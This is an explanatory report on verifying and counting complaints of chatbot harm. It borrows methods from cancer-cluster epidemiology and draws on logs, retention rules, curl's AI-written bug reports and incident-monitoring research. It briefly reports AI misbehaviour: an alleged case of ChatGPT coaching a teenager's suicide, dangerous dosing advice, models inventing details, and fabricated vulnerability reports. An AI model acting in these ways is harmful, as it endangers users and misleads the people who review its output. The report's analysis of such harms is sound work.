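NCMEC can find duplicates automatically because software gives each file a digital fingerprint, or hash, that identifies repeat copies. In 2025, 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted were unique. Hashing doesn't work for complaints, because two people will describe the same error, such as a wrong dose, in different words.

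A language model can handle the difference in wording. The company gives the model each report with written definitions of the fields, and the model fills in the app, the type of error and the type of harm, or enters "unknown". Other software converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then puts reports with similar numbers into provisional groups. A model or a staff member checks these groups against the grouping rule and splits or merges them where needed.

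There is little published evidence on how accurately language models label incidents. The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses them to label entries in the AI Incident Database by severity, cause and type of risk, among other things. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested eight models on ten incidents. Two people with backgrounds in AI research labeled the incidents independently, then agreed on final answers, which the project compared with the models' labels. On severity, cause and broad type of risk, several models agreed with the final answers at least as well as the two people had agreed with each other.

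That bar was low, because the two reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The comparison also favors the models, because each reviewer helped produce the final answers and would presumably match them better than they matched the other reviewer. When two experts disagree this much about how serious a harm was, a better model won't help, and the company has to rewrite the definitions with examples of what counts as minor or severe.

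The models did worst at assigning risk levels under the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the final answers less often than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human benchmark on all five sets of labels. But the team used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions and to test them, so the result may not hold for new incidents. The sample is also so small that changing one label moves a score by ten percentage points.

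A model can also label the same incident differently each time it is run. When the team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave consistent labels 94% of the time, and Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, did so 69% of the time. At 94%, a company that sorted 1,000 reports twice might see about 60 of them change category. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably do better.

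MIT's researchers also warn that models sometimes invent details and tend to keep their ratings within a narrow part of the scale. At intake, if a model guesses the app when the user didn't name one, the report goes into the wrong group and makes that group look larger. Staff can reduce this risk by requiring the model to quote the words in the report that support each entry, and to leave the field blank if there are none.

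The MIT study tested labels on incidents that editors had already selected. It did not test whether a model can tell that two raw complaints describe the same event, so a company will have to measure that itself. Two people could sort the same 200 reports without seeing the model's answers. If the model is right on 90% of them, the margin of error is about plus or minus four percentage points, compared with about 19 if they sort only ten reports. The company should also check which reports the sorting hides. Sidhu and colleagues recommend, in their guidelines for automated monitoring, that rules for suppressing duplicate alerts be open to audit and never hide severe alerts or new kinds of problem. For user reports, that means a person reads every report that mentions a death, a hospital or a child, and every one that the model could not place in a group.

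## Checking that the reported event happened

People who complain about a chatbot may have misread its answer, misremembered it or made it up, so someone has to check what happened before a company spends money looking for a cause. Health departments check reported cancers by searching the cancer registry instead of relying on the caller's list of cases.

### How health departments confirm cancer cases

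Officials usually search for every diagnosis of the cancer type, area and period in question. To look up particular people instead, Arkansas staff need each person's name, date of birth, Social Security number, sex, and race or ethnicity, according to Ramirez Aguilar. Few callers could supply all of that for a neighbor. Staff can confirm a diagnosis only if it was made in 1996 or later, while the patient lived in Arkansas. They may use the latest year's provisional records if these are at least 90% complete. If the records were only 70% complete, ten real cases would look like seven, and staff could miss an excess.

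In 2013, Idaho's cancer registry received reports of suspected clusters at one workplace and in one licensed occupation. *Two Suspected Worksite or Occupational Cancer Clusters*, by Rosenthal, Johnson and colleagues, describes how staff checked the lists of patients they received, then asked for complete rosters that included former workers. Software compared the rosters with the registry by name, birth date and Social Security number, allowing for names that sound alike. Staff resolved doubtful matches by hand.

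At the workplace, investigators compared 1,296 employee records with the cancer registry and found 59 cancers in 56 people. They excluded 21 cancers that dated from before the person started working there and three growths that were benign or had not invaded nearby tissue, leaving 35. In the licensed occupation, they found 78 cancers among 874 records. Neither group had a statistically significant excess of cancer. The comparison required rosters because a list of sick colleagues doesn't show how many people worked there and stayed well.

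Registries also have gaps. Oregon Health Authority's *Cancer Data Inquiries* says that reporting can take up to two years and that the state's registry has no information on smoking or exposures at work. Arkansas collects some of this information, but it is often incomplete. Registries generally record only the patient's address at diagnosis, so Idaho's staff missed anyone who had moved to another state before falling ill. Rosters can be incomplete too. When NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety, evaluated cancers among a school's staff, the school's records limited the evaluation to people employed from 2013 to 2025.

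### Three claims in one complaint

When the man who took a double dose on a chatbot's advice complains to the company, he is making three claims:

- The chatbot told him to take twice the safe dose.
- He became ill and spent two nights in hospital.
- The chatbot's answer contributed to his illness.

Suppose a man reports that a chatbot's bad dosing advice put him in hospital. His report contains three claims: the chatbot gave bad advice, he was harmed, and the advice caused the harm. One claim can be false when another is true. The conversation may show that the chatbot gave the right dose and he misread it. He may have followed bad advice and felt fine. Or he may have received bad advice but gone to hospital because of an infection he already had. Staff should therefore record a separate result for each claim: confirmed, contradicted or unverified.

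An AI developer's logs, the stored records of conversations, are its closest equivalent to a cancer registry. Like a registry, they exist whether or not anyone complains. A registry confirms the harm but has little information about the cause, whereas logs show the suspected cause but usually nothing that happened after the user closed the app. A developer's staff may have only 30 days to check a conversation before it disappears, while Oregon's officials may have to wait two years for a diagnosis to appear in the registry. The logs also belong to the company that the complaint is about, whereas the state keeps the registry.

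### What logs prove, and how long companies keep them

A log is the best evidence of the system's output. It shows the exact words, the date, and parts of the conversation that a user might leave out, such as an earlier request to play a reckless doctor in a story. Users cannot easily alter it, although the company's own staff could.

The table gives the retention rules for three chatbots, taken from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini*. The last two entries for Gemini come from a notice by Google (2025) and may have changed since.

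| Type of conversation | ChatGPT | Claude (consumer accounts) | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | Until the user deletes it | As long as "reasonably necessary"; the user can delete it at any time | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting |
| Deleted by the user | Up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons | Up to 30 days, or longer for legal reasons, disputes or policy violations | Up to three years if a human reviewer has read it |
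| Temporary, or with history turned off | Up to 30 days | Business accounts: up to 30 days, unless flagged for a policy violation | Up to 72 hours |

If a user deletes a conversation out of embarrassment and complains six weeks later, the company has probably erased it. When a report arrives, the company should automatically stop any pending deletion of the conversation, before anyone reads the report.

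How a user complains can affect whether the relevant data is kept. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback, such as a click on the thumbs-down button or a bug report, for five years. A letter to a consumer-protection agency doesn't preserve any data unless the agency contacts the company before the data is deleted.

The longer retention periods are less useful than they look. Anthropic keeps conversations for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as violating its usage policy. Someone who asks an honest question and gets a dangerous answer has not broken the policy, so the conversation would probably not be flagged. At Google, conversations that reviewers have read are not linked to users' accounts. Staff could search them for similar errors, but could not use them to confirm one person's complaint.

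The developer does not always have a complete record of the conversation. If the man runs a freely downloadable model on his own computer, he has the only copy. If he uses an airline's booking assistant, the airline may know who he is while the developer has only the text, and each may delete its records on a different date.

Reading logs also intrudes on users' privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that outside contractors review conversations without users' consent. Staff can use software to search other people's conversations for the same error, then read only a small sample of the matches, with names removed.

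### Screenshots and repeating the question

Most users can send a screenshot or a copied transcript, which they may keep longer than the company keeps its log. But anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser and take a screenshot in about a minute. Honest users also crop out the question, or a warning that followed the answer. A share link is better evidence because it opens a copy on the company's own website, but it may stop working if the user deletes the conversation.

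Staff can use even a poor screenshot to find the company's log of the conversation. If the words match, they no longer need the screenshot. If they can't find the log, they should mark the claim that the event happened as unverified rather than false, because the company may have deleted the log.

Another option is to put the same question to the chatbot again. This can prove that the chatbot can give the reported answer, but not that this user received it. Failing to reproduce the answer is only weak evidence against the user's report, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If it recommends a dangerous dose once in every 100 answers, someone who asks 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing that answer. They would need to ask about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

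A chatbot's answer may also depend on the earlier conversation, on what the chatbot has stored about the user, or on a web page it found that day. Developers can rerun an old version of the model with the same settings, if they have kept both. Outsiders can usually test only the current version, in which the developer may already have fixed the fault.

### Evidence of the harm, and of its cause

To check the second claim, staff need records from outside the company. A hospital's discharge letter can show when the man was admitted and with what diagnosis. Hospitals generally keep such records for years, so getting them is less urgent than getting logs, but staff need the patient's consent to see them. A letter is easy to forge, so in serious cases staff should also ask for his consent to confirm it with the hospital.

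Police and court records need careful reading, because a police report may contain only what the person told an officer, and a lawsuit sets out one side's allegations. A judgment records what the court decided. Ramirez Aguilar cautions that a death certificate may also give the wrong cause of death, because the doctor who completes it may not be the one who knew the patient best.

Many harms leave no official record. Someone who lost money can send a bank statement, but someone who had panic attacks for three weeks and never saw a doctor may have nothing to send. If a company insists on documents, it will mostly confirm harm to people who can afford a doctor or a lawyer.

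The third claim, that the chatbot's answer contributed to the harm, can be easier to support than a claim about what caused someone's cancer. Oregon's health authority says its data cannot explain why a particular person developed cancer. But if the man asked about the dose at 8 p.m., took that dose at 9 p.m. and had a blood test at midnight that showed an overdose, the order of events is good evidence that the answer contributed. Staff should still ask whether he had seen the same dose elsewhere or had already decided to take it.

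It is much harder to tell whether an AI contributed to harm that builds up slowly, as when someone becomes suicidal over months of conversations with it while also losing a job. In the preliminary review, reviewers only have to establish whether the AI could plausibly have contributed. The investigation can then examine whether it did.

Here is how the checks might work on 80 complaints that a chatbot told the user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The numbers are invented.

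| Result of looking for the conversation | Complaints |
|---|---|
| User refused permission or did not reply | 12 |
| Company had already deleted the conversation | 8 |
| Chatbot had told the user to ask a doctor before stopping | 9 |
| Chatbot had told the user to stop | 51 |

After confirming the first claim in 51 complaints and contradicting it in nine, staff write to the 51 users. Fourteen send medical records showing that they became ill after they stopped taking the medicine, 22 describe an illness but have no records, and 15 either kept taking the medicine or came to no harm. In ten of the 14 sets of records, a doctor names stopping the medicine as a likely cause of the illness.

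Reporting only those ten as real would be misleading, and treating the 20 complaints without a conversation as false would be wrong. Of the 60 complaints that staff could check, 85% accurately described what the chatbot said. If the other 20 are similar, 17 of them are accurate too. They may not be similar, because people who invented a story have a good reason to refuse permission, so the company should report the 20 separately.

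### What a regulator can check without logs

If the same 80 people had complained to a state agency, the agency would have only their letters and any screenshots they attached. It could confirm some of the illnesses from medical records at least as well as the company could, since patients may trust it more. But it could not reliably separate the 51 users who got the bad advice from the nine who misread good advice, which the company could do in a day or two. The agency could ask the company for the answers, but it would have to take them on trust.

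A regulator most urgently needs the power to make companies preserve records. A subpoena sent three months after a complaint can't recover a conversation that the company deleted in the first month. On the day it receives a complaint, the regulator should be able to order the company to keep the conversation in question, without first showing that anyone broke the law.

Courts can already order companies to preserve records during a lawsuit. In 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected a huge number of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. An order limited to the conversations in a complaint would harm privacy far less.

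The agency also needs the power to get the conversation directly from the company, with the user's consent, so that nobody can edit it on the way. Until then, it can suggest that users download their conversations or request a copy of their personal data, which people in the European Union and California have a legal right to do. Users could still alter these copies before sending them to the agency.

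An agency should be able to require the company to search all its logs for the same error, as Idaho searched the complete rosters. To test the search, agency staff could use ordinary accounts to hold a few conversations containing the error, then check whether the company finds them.

### False and machine-written reports

Anyone can now use a language model to write a convincing false complaint in a minute. The project behind curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, has dealt with a similar problem for longer than most organizations. For years it paid rewards to people who found security flaws in the program. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote that a security team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week, and that assessing one could take from hours to several days.

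Many of the reports at that time were fabrications. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one that named a function curl does not have, claimed a crash that does not happen, and included an invented debugging session as proof. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to a Russian news item, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026).

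Stenberg tried asking people to declare whether they had used AI. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning people did not work either, because they could open new accounts the next day. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, even then Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good reports made with the help of AI, so rejecting every report that involved AI would have missed real flaws.

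The fabricated reports have since almost disappeared. In April, Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) said that the share of reports confirmed was back to 15% to 16%, and that reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. By October, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), every recent report involved AI to some extent, and the reports were typically accurate. This improvement came after the rewards ended and models got better, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A company that offers compensation for AI harm should not assume that better models alone will prevent false claims.

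Curl's team now struggles with the number of true reports. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its members could rest. In October it received about ten a day for a time, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. It then moved reports of low and medium severity to a public website, where outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, described this as a way to survive the flood of reports.

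In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the curl team 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and following the advice in the last one would have created the flaw it warned about. By December 5, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, the team had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication and had postponed another 25 findings from the scanner until after its next release.

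AI companies may see the same change from invented stories to accurate reports of faults that have hurt nobody. Stenberg observes that AI tends to find bugs that no user has run into. Someone could leave an AI agent questioning a chatbot overnight and submit 500 wrong answers in the morning. The chatbot would really have given all 500 answers, but nobody would have acted on them. The company should fix the dangerous ones and count all 500 separately from reports by people who were harmed.

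Curl's experience also shows why failing to confirm a problem should not count as disproof. In August 2026, Stenberg wrote that tools from OpenAI and Anthropic could find no more flaws in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that the security company AISLE found six more within days, using its own AI system. The curl team will reassess a report it has dismissed if someone makes a convincing argument (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*).

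The curl team can test a claim without trusting the person who sent it, because its code is public and many reports now include a short program that triggers the flaw. A regulator can't do this with reports of AI harm, where the closest equivalent is a reference number for the stored conversation. If a developer can look up a conversation in five minutes, checking 1,000 reports takes 83 hours, or about two full-time staff for a week. An agency without logs might spend two hours on each report, writing to people and examining screenshots. It would then need 2,000 hours, or 50 staff for a week, and would still accept some forgeries.

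A company could reduce that work by giving users a code for any conversation they want to report. The agency would send the company the code and the words the user quoted, and the company would say only whether they match. The agency could then reject an invented conversation in minutes without reading anyone's private messages.

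## Comparing the reports with what chance would produce

Once a health department has confirmed its cases, it has to judge whether there are more of them than chance would produce. An AI company that has confirmed 51 bad answers has to make the same judgment, usually with much less data.

### The standardized incidence ratio

The standardized incidence ratio (SIR) is the number of observed cases divided by the number expected, so an SIR of 1.0 means there is no excess. To calculate the expected number, staff apply the cancer rates of a larger population, usually the state, to the area's residents in each age group and add up the results. They do this by age group because cancer is more common in older people, and a town with many retirees would otherwise appear to have an excess.

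Foster and colleagues give an example of a county with 650 cases. The last column of the table shows the results of applying their method to each age group as well as to the total.

| Age | Residents | State rate per 1,000 | Expected | Observed | SIR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 20,000 | 1 | 20 | 50 | 2.50 (1.86–3.24) |
| 50–59 | 23,000 | 7 | 161 | 150 | 0.93 (0.79–1.09) |
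| 60–69 | 25,000 | 10 | 250 | 200 | 0.80 (0.69–0.91) |
| 70 and over | 15,000 | 15 | 225 | 250 | 1.11 (0.98–1.25) |
| Total | 83,000 | | 656 | 650 | 0.99 (0.92–1.07) |

The interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the ratio. Random counts of this kind (a Poisson distribution) have a standard deviation equal to the square root of their mean, so large counts vary by more cases than small ones. The square root of the count is easier to work with, because its standard deviation is about one half whatever the mean. About 95% of values fall within 1.96 standard deviations, which here is 0.98. Squaring the two limits turns them back into cases, and dividing by the expected number turns them into ratios:

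95% interval = (√observed ± 0.98)² / expected

For the whole county, the square root of 650 is 25.50. Subtracting and adding 0.98 gives 24.52 and 26.48, whose squares are about 601 and 701. Dividing these by 656 gives an interval of 0.92 to 1.07, which includes 1.0, so the total shows no sign of an excess.

The youngest group looks very different, with 50 cases where the state's rates predict 20. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. These figures just illustrate the arithmetic, but an official in a real county who looked only at the total would miss the one group that needs explaining.

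The result also depends on the comparison population, which Foster and colleagues advise choosing before calculating anything. It should resemble the area's population in age and income but differ in exposure to the suspected hazard. If a department compares one refinery town with another, and both refineries cause cancer, the SIR will be close to 1.0.

### Small numbers and many comparisons

Most suspected clusters involve far fewer than 650 cases. Suppose a department finds five cases of a rare cancer in an area where it expected 1.2. The SIR is 4.2, and the interval runs from 1.3 to 8.6, so the true risk could be anywhere from a third above normal to more than eight times normal. The formula is only approximate for small counts. The exact upper limit here is 9.7, and with no cases the formula fails because both limits are the same. Foster and colleagues suggest exact methods for small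 samples, which any statistics package can run.

If the risk in the area is normal, chance will produce five or more cases about eight times in 1,000. That many cases would be fairly strong evidence of a real excess in one area that the department picked in advance. But a state with 1,000 such areas should expect about eight false alarms for one cancer, and about 155 if its staff check every area for 20 equally rare cancers. Even a county with 50 areas has roughly a one in three chance of at least one false alarm for a single cancer.

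Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. A department that calculates many ratios can demand stronger evidence, for example by using a 99% interval instead of a 95% one, but it will then miss more real excesses. Even with a 95% interval, it misses most of them in small areas. If the true risk in the area with 1.2 expected cases were double the normal risk, the department would see at least five cases, the number needed for the interval to exclude 1.0, less than 10% of the time. In an area with ten times as many residents, it would expect 12 cases and need 20, and it would detect a doubled risk about 82% of the time.

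An unremarkable SIR in a small area therefore does not rule out an excess of cancer there. Foster and colleagues recommend calculating the chance of detecting an excess of a given size before choosing the type of analysis, and warn against using statistical significance as the only test.

### Boundaries drawn after the cases are known

The calculation is not valid if someone draws the boundary around known cases, as the Texas sharpshooter would. The narrower the boundary, the worse the cluster looks. Here are three boundaries around the same five patients, in a town where the normal rate is three cases per 10,000 people over the period.

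| Boundary | Residents | Expected | Observed | SIR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The streets where the patients live | 1,000 | 0.3 | 5 | 16.7 (5.3–34.5) |
| The census tract | 4,000 | 1.2 | 5 | 4.2 (1.3–8.6) |
| The whole town | 20,000 | 6.0 | 7 | 1.2 (0.5–2.2) |

Using too large an area can hide a real problem. If a contaminated well supplied only those streets, the town-wide figure would include 19,000 people who never drank the water. The department should base the boundary on the suspected hazard, such as the homes on one water system, or use one that existed before anyone complained. Foster and colleagues describe trying several scales as a common way to see how much the result depends on the choice. The department should choose the dates just as carefully, because five cases look worse over two years than over ten.

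The cleanest check is to count again using only new data. If the residents noticed cases diagnosed up to 2024, investigators can count cases from 2025 onward, which played no part in raising the suspicion. Collecting enough new cases of a rare cancer could take a decade. An AI company that suspects a fault because of last week's complaints can define the fault today and count how many of next week's conversations show it.

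### When complaints are the only count

In a cancer review, a resident's call can lead the health department to count cases, but it counts them from the cancer registry, so more calls would not change the standardized incidence ratio (SIR). A screening campaign can still raise the number of diagnoses without any change in the number of people who have cancer.

Complaints are often the only count of AI harm. Their number depends on how much people use the system (called *exposure* here), how often use leads to harm, and how many of the people harmed report it.

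reports = use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose reports of harmful health advice from a chatbot rise from 200 to 600 in a year. Any of these explanations would fit:

| | Health conversations | Harms per 10,000 conversations | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100 million | 1 | 2% | 200 |
| This year, if use grew | 300 million | 1 | 2% | 600 |
| If the chatbot became more dangerous | 100 million | 3 | 2% | 600 |
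| If a news story prompted people to report | 100 million | 1 | 6% | 600 |
| If the chatbot became safer but more popular | 400 million | 0.5 | 3% | 600 |

In the last row, each conversation is half as risky as before, but the number of people harmed has doubled from 10,000 to 20,000. A company needs the rate to decide whether its latest model is worse than the previous one, and a regulator deciding how much attention the problem deserves also needs the total.

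The company knows how much people use its product, which a regulator usually doesn't. It can also count some faults, though not any injuries they cause, without waiting for complaints. If about one health conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous answer, a random sample of 100,000 health conversations will contain about ten, and the formula above gives an interval of 5 to 17. Staff could not read all 100,000 conversations, but a language model could pick out the suspicious ones for them to check.

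How use is measured also matters. In October 2026 OpenAI said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). If a service has ten million teenage users and 40 of them come to harm, the rate is four per million. If 30 of those 40 were among the 200,000 users (2%) with very long sessions, the rate is 150 per million in that group and about one per million among everyone else. An average over all users would hide the higher rate in this group, much as the county total hid the excess among people in their forties.

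### A test with self-driving cars

Epidemiologists who track infectious diseases also work with late and incomplete counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow from them the idea of assigning a harm to a phase when nobody can measure its exact rate. They propose six phases:

- No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody could see one.
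- Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic and very infrequent for the amount of use.
- Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents are growing faster than use, without effective controls.
- Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level.
- Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
- Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild, and the controls work.

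A harm can also move backward, for instance if a safeguard stops working.

The paper corrects the counts in three ways before assigning a phase. The first correction is for delay. If past records show that only 40% of events reach the database within a month, and 20 events from last month have arrived so far, the best estimate for that month is 50. Without this step, which epidemiologists call nowcasting, every harm would seem to be declining. The second correction divides the counts by a measure of use. The third uses Google searches for the topic to estimate how much of a rise comes from publicity.

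The researchers tested the method on self-driving cars because California has something close to a cancer registry for them. Companies that test the cars on the state's public roads must report the miles driven and, within ten days, every collision. The researchers compared these records with the AI Incident Database, which depends largely on press coverage. Between July 2014 and February 2025, the database had 75 incidents involving such cars, drawn from 565 reports, with none in 57% of the months. The mean reporting delay was 170 days. A few very late reports probably account for much of that, since the researchers' fitted curve implies a median of roughly 17 days.

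The press-based record was a poor guide to the collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised it to at most 0.20. When each month was assigned a phase from each source separately, the two phases matched 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and Cruise suspended its service. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the risk appeared to rise in the incident database because the press was writing about Cruise.

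This comparison probably makes the database look somewhat worse than it is, because the database also includes incidents outside California and some that did not involve a self-driving car, such as one about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. The two sources would not have matched exactly even with perfect press coverage. But anyone who used the database to track the safety of these cars would have had the same problem.

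Mileage figures cover December 2020 to November 2024. In that period the database recorded 39 incidents and the cars drove 23.4 million miles, or about 1.7 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per mile declined. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving explains the number of incidents better than growing danger does. That is plausible, but the decline in the rate could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

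### Why the authors want people to make the judgment

The paper concludes that software should not assign the phases by itself. Its results show that the automatic labels are fragile. Moving one cutoff slightly reduced the share of months in the "endemic and unmitigated" phase from 30% to 10%. The rules also put self-driving cars in "rapid expansion" in February 2025, based on an adjusted count of four incidents that month, while the accompanying forecast was for a return to fewer than one a month.

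The paper proposes that a panel of experts use the statistics alongside what they know about the technology. To show how this might work, it reviews the incident reports, leaving out those involving Teslas, whose drivers were supposed to be supervising, and identifies three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, Cruise's deployment by June 2022, and Cruise's departure after October 2023. Two of these correspond to major shifts in the collision data. This shows that a knowledgeable reader can get more out of the reports than the software did, but the turning points were chosen by people who already knew how events had turned out. A better test would give an independent panel the reports up to a certain date and ask it to assign a phase before seeing the collision records.

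Their second case, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people), has no collision records to check against and no count of use. They analyzed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a substitute for usage data, they counted the "stars" that people had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a software-sharing site, and halved each star's weight every 24 months as the tools aged. A star is a kind of bookmark, so it measures interest in a tool rather than how many fakes people made with it.

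The raw count stayed close to zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After the corrections, the risk rose a year earlier, in March 2022, and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. The jump remained under most changes to the settings, although its date moved by several months in some versions. The paper describes the harm since then as endemic and unmitigated, although it would count as mitigated under a strict application of the paper's six-phase rules. The researchers overrode the rules because they knew of no measure that had permanently lowered the risk, which is the kind of judgment they want experts to make.

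The corrected risk depends heavily on the number of stars, which stands in for use of the tools. From February to September 2025, the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, its highest level, yet the corrected risk was back near its historical average because the number of stars had grown so much. The paper leaves open whether each use of the tools had become less harmful or stars had grown faster than use.

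Experts can also judge whether anyone is able to act. Uber stopped its tests within days after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but nobody can withdraw a deepfake tool that thousands of anonymous people have copied. A chatbot run by one company is more like the cars, because the company can withdraw it. The company also has exact usage figures, and a regulator that asks for reports of harm should ask for those figures at the same time, broken down by month and product.

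### Suicides among a chatbot's users

Exact usage figures are not enough when the harm is also common among people who don't use the product. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users, about the number Platformer reported for ChatGPT in October 2025, and a regulator receives 20 reports in a year of people who died by suicide after talking to it. About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, according to World Health Organization data cited by Fortune (2025). That is 8.8 per 100,000 in a population of 8.2 billion. If the chatbot's users die by suicide at the same rate, about 70,000 of them will do so each year, or 1,350 a week, even if the chatbot has no effect.

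OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly made a similar calculation. He started from 15,000 suicides a week and assumed that 10% of those people used ChatGPT, which gives 1,500. Both estimates are rough because users differ from the rest of the world in age, country and health, and the true figure could easily be a third higher or lower.

The 20 reports can't be used as the observed number of deaths, because they include only deaths that somebody connected with the chatbot and reported. Dividing them by the 70,000 expected deaths would give an SIR of 0.0003, which would wrongly suggest that the chatbot had prevented almost every suicide among its users. More complaints wouldn't solve this problem. In November, Fortune (2025) reported seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions, but we couldn't estimate the rate from seventy such lawsuits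 either.

The chatbot could still be doing a lot of harm or good. If it raised or lowered its users' risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent 700 deaths a year. Chance alone can move a yearly count of 70,000 by about 520 in either direction, so 700 extra deaths would barely stand out, and only if someone counted every death and knew the expected number to within a fraction of a percent. Nobody is close to having either number. A study that compared users with similar non-users might do better, but it would be part of an investigation rather than screening.

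A single conversation can be far more useful than the count. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his suicide (O'Brien, 2025, *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to 'suicide coach'*). If a transcript shows a chatbot doing that, the company knows one way its product can contribute to a death. It can look for the same behavior in other conversations, test for it and correct it, even if it never learns whether suicides have risen.

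NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Her case shows that a person may disclose such thoughts only to a chatbot, but it can't show whether she would have lived if she had never used one.

Testers can also look for a failure directly. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* described tests on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent account received an alert. If alerts normally reached half of parents, the chance that a dozen independent accounts would all fail to produce one would be 1 in 4,096. Testers can therefore learn a lot about a safeguard from a small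 test when they know exactly how many times they tried it.

But the accounts may have failed for the same reason. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent and child link their accounts, so most of the tests may have ended too early, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a Reuters report. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced alerts. Rerunning the test a week after linking the accounts would settle much of the dispute.

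### What OpenAI's estimates can be used for

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentages of users show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT. Based on 800 million weekly users, Platformer converted two of the percentages to 1.2 million people each and the third to 560,000.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
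|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. The figures also include false alarms. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 400,000 users had signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A detector that found 80% of them and wrongly flagged three in every 10,000 other users would flag about 560,000 people, 43% of them wrongly.

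ChatGPT may not have harmed any of these people. Many would have been in crisis without it, and the percentages can't show how many. For comparison, Platformer cites a survey figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness: 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. This is useful background, but dividing one figure by the other would not give an SIR. The survey asked young Americans about a whole year, while OpenAI looked for signs in one week's conversations among users of all ages around the world.

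The estimates are more useful for judging how many people a fault could affect. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning each week, that would be 12,000 people. In its own tests, OpenAI scored its updated model as meeting its standards in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. But it chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use and can't be multiplied by 1.2 million to estimate how many people get bad responses.

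Trends also need caution, because OpenAI says its methods will change and future measurements may not be directly comparable with these. When it changes them, it could run the old and new methods on the same week of conversations and publish both results. Readers could then see how much of a trend comes from the new methods rather than from users.

### Comparing shares when nobody knows how many people use a product

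Drug regulators often receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took the drug. In that case, they use *disproportionality analysis*, which compares the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix about all the others. If liver problems make up an unusually large share of the complaints about one drug compared with other drugs, regulators look more closely.

A regulator could do the same with AI products. Suppose it has 7,000 reports, including 1,000 about chatbot A.

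| | Reports of a dangerous dose | All other reports | Total | Share about doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 | 940 | 1,000 | 6% |
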